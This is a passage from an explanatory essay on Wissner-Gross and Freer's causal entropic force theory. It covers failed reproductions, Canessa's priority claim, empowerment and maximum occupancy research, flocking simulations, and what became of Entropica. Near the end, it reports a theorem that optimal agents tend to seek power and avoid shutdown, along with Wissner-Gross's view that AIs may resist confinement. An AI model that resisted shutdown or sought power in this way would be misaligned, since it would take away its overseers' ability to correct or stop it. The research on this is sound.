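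This evidence makes it plausible that Wissner-Gross and Freer's results came from a sensible measure of open futures that their equation fails to express. It does not establish which calculation they ran, but the simulation software they promised to make available would.

### Attempts to repeat the particle in a box

At least one programmer has tried to rebuild the simplest simulation, Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle in a box, from the paper and its supplement. The project has been on GitHub since 2017. In November 2024 the programmer wrote that the code could not reproduce the experiment reliably. That version estimated how likely the particle was to finish at each place and then moved it towards the most likely one. The programmer noticed that the particle was going the wrong way and reported an error in the code.

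By December 2024 the author had changed the program to estimate the probability density of each whole random walk and convert the results into "volume fractions", for use in an algorithm on page 11 of the supplement to Wissner-Gross and Freer. The particle still didn't move to the centre. The author wrote, "I am not sure why and would welcome any help!"

If Kappen's argument is right, a correct calculation over whole paths should fail. But a program with a reported bug can fail for many other reasons, and it is difficult to estimate the density of long paths from a limited sample, so the failure is weak evidence against the paper.

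The evidence on the other side is similarly weak. *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, which is anonymous, adapts another person's Python program and reports that the particle ends up at the centre of the box and stays close to it. This program also looks only at where the random walks end, but it steers away from the most common end points, which is the opposite of the rule in the November 2024 project. That difference may explain why the particle in that project went the wrong way. If the report is accurate, it fits the suggestion that measuring end points can produce the published behaviour.

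### Canessa's claim to priority

Enrique Canessa (2013) objected that the equations weren't new. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, from August 2013, he wrote that the main relations had already appeared in his 2004 work at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, on a model in which moving particles that don't interact form an elastic body. He did not dispute the simulations, and wrote that the new theory "may beautifully induce sophisticated behaviors".

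Canessa set the equations from the two papers side by side, and they look alike. Both papers define a force as a temperature times the gradient of an entropy, then rewrite it as a sum of terms of the form (gradient of p) × ln p, where p is a probability. They then replace the gradient of p with a force f times p, which gives a sum of f p ln p, apart from constants.

Much of this resemblance follows from standard calculus. The second line follows from the first for any entropy of the form −Σ p ln p, if the probabilities always add up to one. The third line is similar because both derivations use exponential functions, whose gradients are proportional to the functions themselves. Canessa's exponentials come from the standard distribution of energies at a fixed temperature, and Wissner-Gross and Freer's come from Gaussian noise.

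The symbols also stand for different things. In Canessa's equations, p is the probability that the system is in a particular state, and f describes how the energy of that state changes as the particles shift. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's equations, p is the probability of a whole future path, and f is the first random kick along it. Canessa's equations contain no time horizon, so his force is much closer to the ordinary pull of a stretched rubber band. He can fairly claim to have published similar algebra first, but not the idea of a force that depends on possible futures.

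Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply to either Canessa or Kappen.

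## What later research and events showed

Research on agents that keep their options open began before Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper, and most of the work since then has used measures other than theirs. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. By 2008 they had used it to balance a pole on a cart.

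### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. For an agent in state x, it is

C(x) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is a sequence of actions, S is the agent's sensor reading afterward, H is entropy, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. H(S) measures the variety of possible readings. H(S | A) measures the variety due to chance that remains once the actions are fixed.

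Causal path entropy involves no such subtraction. If four buttons each lead reliably to a different room, empowerment is 2 bits. If instead every button sends the agent to one of sixteen rooms at random, the outcome has 4 bits of entropy but empowerment is zero, because the agent's choice makes no difference. A causal entropic force would favour the random buttons. In a world without chance, the causal entropic force vanishes, but empowerment can still be high because different choices can lead to different outcomes.

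The standard version of empowerment also looks only at where the agent ends up, so Kappen's argument for a zero force doesn't apply to it. In the earlier example of the simplified pole, a disturbance doubles at each step when the pole is upright and halves when it hangs down. If the agent makes three pushes whose variances add up to 3, and its sensor's error has a variance of 1, empowerment is 3 bits for the upright pole and about 1.2 bits for the hanging one.

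In Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), the agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. They worked out where each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes would leave the pole, and calculated empowerment from the results. At every step the agent chose the push that led to the more empowered state. This kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given the agent that goal. A pole leaning to one side but swinging back towards the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one, but the agent couldn't reach those states by its own pushes, so it kept the pole upright.

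Wissner-Gross and Freer reported a harder result because their pole started out hanging down, whereas in Klyubin and colleagues' model, a pole that leaned too far would fall whatever the agent did. Tiomkin and colleagues later used empowerment to swing up a hanging pendulum. Their agent could apply only a weak torque and looked half a second ahead, yet it rocked the pendulum back and forth until it stood upright after about 13 seconds. The "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing took about 10 seconds. A rule closely related to Wissner-Gross and Freer's can therefore produce their best-known result, but it favors states that are sensitive to the agent's next action and discards the variability that the agent can't control.

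Empowerment can also identify states that matter to a task nobody has specified. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, tested it on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. Over three actions, the taxi could bring about the equivalent of roughly 5 distinct outcomes from the least empowered states and 16 from the most empowered. Empowerment was high at the centre of the grid, as expected. It was also high where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the taxi, at the destination, because the taxi could pick up or drop off the passenger only in those places.

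Anyone who uses empowerment has to decide how finely the agent can tell outcomes apart. In a continuous world without chance, every action leads to a slightly different outcome, so all states would have the same maximum empowerment. Jung and colleagues avoided this by adding a little random noise, and Tiomkin and colleagues found it essential to include sensor error.

Empowerment researchers saw Wissner-Gross's theory as a cruder version of their own. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, described it as a "simpler proto-empowerment" that might link their principle to basic physics if somebody could derive the still unproven entropy production principle from that physics. Their own claim about living things was narrower than his. They proposed that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, which allows for an ape that does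 have one, such as getting a grape.

### Agents that use their options

An agent can keep its options open without ever using them. This is the main complaint behind the maximum occupancy principle, which a group at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona first put forward in 2022. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents act to make their future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible. Their agent maximises

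V = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(action) + β H(next state)]

H(action) is the entropy of the agent's choice at step t, and H(next state) is the entropy of what follows after it acts. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, a number just below 1, gives the distant future less weight. This is a path entropy, like Wissner-Gross and Freer's, but it includes the agent's own choices, and the agent may have more choices in some places than in others.

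The formula gives the agent a reason to stay alive. Suppose it can choose freely among nine actions at every step, with γ = 0.99, α = 1 and β = 0. Each step is worth ln 9, about 2.2, and an endless life is worth about 220. Death is worth zero, because a dead agent has only one available action. A hungry agent will therefore accept a few steps with no real choice if they lead to food.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. It explored all four rooms, and when its energy was low it went straight to the food. An agent that sought only food spent most of its time beside one food source, even though the researchers made some of its actions random so that it lived as long on average as the first agent. A third agent moved purely at random and soon starved.

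In the cart-pole test, an agent died if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. An agent rewarded for staying alive held the pole nearly upright, while the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side across the permitted range, which the researchers likened to dancing. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot that died if its body touched the ground or rose too high. It learned to walk without any reward for moving, and sometimes jumped and spun.

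Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran empowerment agents in the first two of these worlds. In one, the agents shuttled between the middle of a room and the food, and in the other they kept the pole close to upright. The researchers extended this criticism to causal entropy by citing earlier work, without simulating a causal entropy agent. The criticism does fit Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle in a box.

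Marcus and Davis had objected that the set-up determines whether the right behaviour emerges. Results from Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues partly support this objection. In open, uniform space, their agent wanders at random. They describe energy limits and fatal states as "critical for generating interesting behaviors", and they themselves chose to make a pole angle of 37 degrees fatal.

But the set-up doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. The agents in each comparison lived in the same world under the same rules and behaved differently because they had different objectives. Hunger and death are also less arbitrary than a string puzzle with carefully chosen masses, since every animal faces them. The objection is stronger against the claim that intelligence comes from the entropy formula alone, because an agent that must eat and avoid dying has something very like goals, even if nobody lists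 them as rewards.

### Flocks

Researchers have pursued the idea longest in the study of animal groups and crowds. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) argued that individuals can often keep more futures open by staying with a group. In 2019 Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, of the University of Warwick, applied future state maximisation to simulated flocks. Each agent chose the action that led to the greatest variety of future views, and the agents flew together, aligned with one another and avoided collisions without any rules for doing so.

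Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, simulate such a flock with 50 agents on a plane. At each step an agent can carry on, speed up, slow down, or turn about 11 degrees to either side. It sees through a ring of 40 sensors, each registering either another agent or open sky. The agent looks four steps ahead, which gives up to 625 sequences of actions, and assumes that everyone else will keep going straight. It then takes whichever immediate action leads to the most varied set of views. The program cuts short any sequence that would cause a collision, which tends to favour safer actions. Collision avoidance therefore comes partly from the rule for which futures count, much as the rule for the walls determines whether a particle goes to the centre of its box.

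These agents have nowhere in particular to go. To study leadership, Turley and Turner wanted some of them to prefer a direction, and for this they had to add a separate energy term:

score of an action = ω × (movement in the preferred direction) + entropy of future views

ω sets the strength of the preference. When ω was small, the flock stayed together. When it was larger, or the preferred direction was further from the flock's heading, the agents with a preference left, sometimes alone and sometimes taking others with them. Adding a tendency to line up with the four nearest neighbours helped hold the flock together, but only up to a point.

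The added term is what the grape example would lead us to expect. Entropy can keep a bird in the flock, but it doesn't determine which tree the bird sleeps in. The two terms combine easily, as a defender of Wissner-Gross could point out, but the resulting agent still has a preference that somebody gave it.

Other rules for keeping options open don't produce flocks of this kind. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) gave 125 agents a built-in tendency to line up with their neighbours, then let each one steer to maximise its own empowerment, a measure of how much control it had over its heading. The agents all ended up going the same way without this steering, but split into two streams moving in opposite directions with it. An agent in a fully aligned flock has little control over its heading because its neighbours keep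 pulling it back into line.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with the cohesive flocks of the 2019 model, but they did not run the two rules side by side. The models also differ in how the agents move and what they sense, and Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters, so the different patterns can't be attributed to the rules alone. The comparison does show that "keep your options open" isn't specific enough to predict whether a group will hold together. A modeller has to specify which options count and what they range over.

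Shah and colleagues also tested two pendulums joined by an elastic cord, each trying to maximise its own empowerment. When the two had similar strength, both could stand upright. When one was much stronger, it often stood upright and held the other down. Wissner-Gross had mentioned his cooperating disks when io9 asked about friendly AI. If causal entropic forces behave like empowerment in this respect, such cooperation depends on the parties being about equally strong.

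None of this establishes that animals follow such rules. Turley and Turner note similarities between their simulated flocks and flocks of starlings, but simple alignment rules also produce flocks. Shah and colleagues list fitting their models to data from real flocks as future work.

### Options as a by-product of goals

Wissner-Gross explained goals as a result of keeping options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), AI safety researcher Alexander Turner (not the Warwick physicist), Logan Smith and colleagues reversed this explanation. They proved that, in many environments, most goals make it best to keep options open.

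Suppose an agent must turn left, towards one final destination, or right, towards a junction from which it can reach any of three others. If the four destinations have random values, the best one lies to the right three times in four. An agent that wants only to reach the best destination will therefore usually turn right, even though it places no value on having a choice.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent knows which state it is in, and that it acts optimally. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. For results about final destinations, the agent must care about the distant future almost as much as the present. In the proof, "most goals" means most of the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different states, and the goals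 that evolution or a training process produces may be an unusual selection of these.

Where these conditions hold, the result explains much of the appeal of Wissner-Gross's idea. An ape that loves grapes has good reason to stay out of cages, whether or not it cares about freedom. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the goal is within reach. An agent with a goal will give up its options to achieve it, as a chess player does by ending the game with checkmate, while an agent that values only open futures will not. On this point, ordinary behaviour fits the goal-based explanation better.

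The theorem also gives some support to Wissner-Gross's suggestion that artificial intelligences may resist confinement. Turner, Smith and colleagues found that many environments where somebody can shut the agent down have the symmetries the theorem requires. An agent with almost any goal does badly if it can't act, so it may have a reason to avoid shutdown that has nothing to do with causal entropy.

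### Entropica and Wissner-Gross after 2013

Ball had written that Entropica's success would depend on whether it could deal with real problems. There is little sign that it did. Wissner-Gross's CV, whose latest entries date from 2024, lists four businesses he founded, including one acquired in 2016. Entropica isn't among them. The CV includes the 2012 provisional application for a "Causal entropy engine", but no full application or granted patent with that title. In the United States, a provisional application lapses after a year unless the inventor follows it with a full one.

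The 2013 article is the only technical paper on the theory listed in Wissner-Gross's CV. His later technical papers cover subjects such as human-robot teams, tamper-proof images and the placement of electrocardiogram leads, and none has causal entropy in its title. He may have used the method elsewhere, such as in unpublished work at Gemedy, a company he founded in 2011 to build "intelligent government systems". Gemedy was still running when he compiled the CV.

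Wissner-Gross kept promoting the idea in essays for Edge, a website that put one broad question to scientists and writers each year. In *Intelligence As a Property*, he argued that people should stop thinking of intelligence as a static property. He described upright walking, tool use and social cooperation as "side effects of a deeper dynamical process" aimed at maximising future freedom of action. This argument treats the four simulations as evidence about human intelligence, a step that had worried Ball after he saw the promotional video.

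"Engines of freedom", in a 2015 collection, extended the argument to machines. Wissner-Gross predicted that intelligent machines would think about how to make themselves freer, and thought that destructive behaviour would be unintelligent because it is hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom. As a precaution, he suggested designing machines to maximise human freedom of action instead of their own. The two pendulums are a small counterexample to the optimistic part of his argument, since the stronger one kept its own freedom by taking away the other's.

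"Datasets over algorithms", in a 2017 collection, offered an explanation of progress in AI that did not rely on causal entropic forces. Wissner-Gross compared the dates of several well-known AI advances with those of the algorithms and datasets behind them. On average, the algorithms were about eighteen years old when the advances came, and the datasets were less than three. He concluded that a shortage of good data might be holding AI back more than a shortage of ideas.

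Wissner-Gross has since founded a company, Physical Superintelligence, where he is chief scientist. He also writes a daily newsletter and co-hosts a technology podcast. He remains prominent in AI but does not appear to have published the biological mechanism he was working on in 2017.

### The theory and the course of AI

None of the leading AI systems that followed was based on causal entropic forcing. Go is a good test, because Wissner-Gross and Freer had cited Go programs in support of their idea. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it chose moves by estimating its chance of winning. Its designers had given it the goal of winning, whereas Entropica was supposed to act without being given a goal.

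Language models have goals of a sort too. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them using human judgements and rewards for correct answers. Shah and colleagues, who advocate the alternative to engineered rewards and expert demonstrations, wrote in April 2026 that these "remain the standard framework for training artificial agents".

Entropy does have a supporting role in AI. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a common technique gives the agent a bonus for varied actions so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of doing things. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with an algorithm of this kind after setting its rewards to zero. They note that rewards are normally still the main driver of behaviour in such methods. The technique also developed independently of Wissner-Gross and Freer's work.

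Marcus and Davis were right to doubt this principle, but later progress in AI has weakened the case for their general preference for analysing particular problems over looking for a single principle. In 2026 a single model can hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems. Most of its breadth comes from training one kind of network on one simple task, predicting the next piece of text, without first building in a theory of grammar.

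Marcus and Davis could fairly reply that the analysis is in the data. A language model learns from an enormous record of people working on particular problems, and developers train it further in areas such as mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Entropica, by contrast, was supposed to find its own objectives without such a record. Still, this training isn't the kind of problem-by-problem design that Marcus and Davis had in mind. Davis's remark to Ball that useful AI programs seldom have much parsimony now needs qualifying as well, because the objective that produces most of a language model's ability can be written in one line, even though the trained networks are huge and hard to understand.
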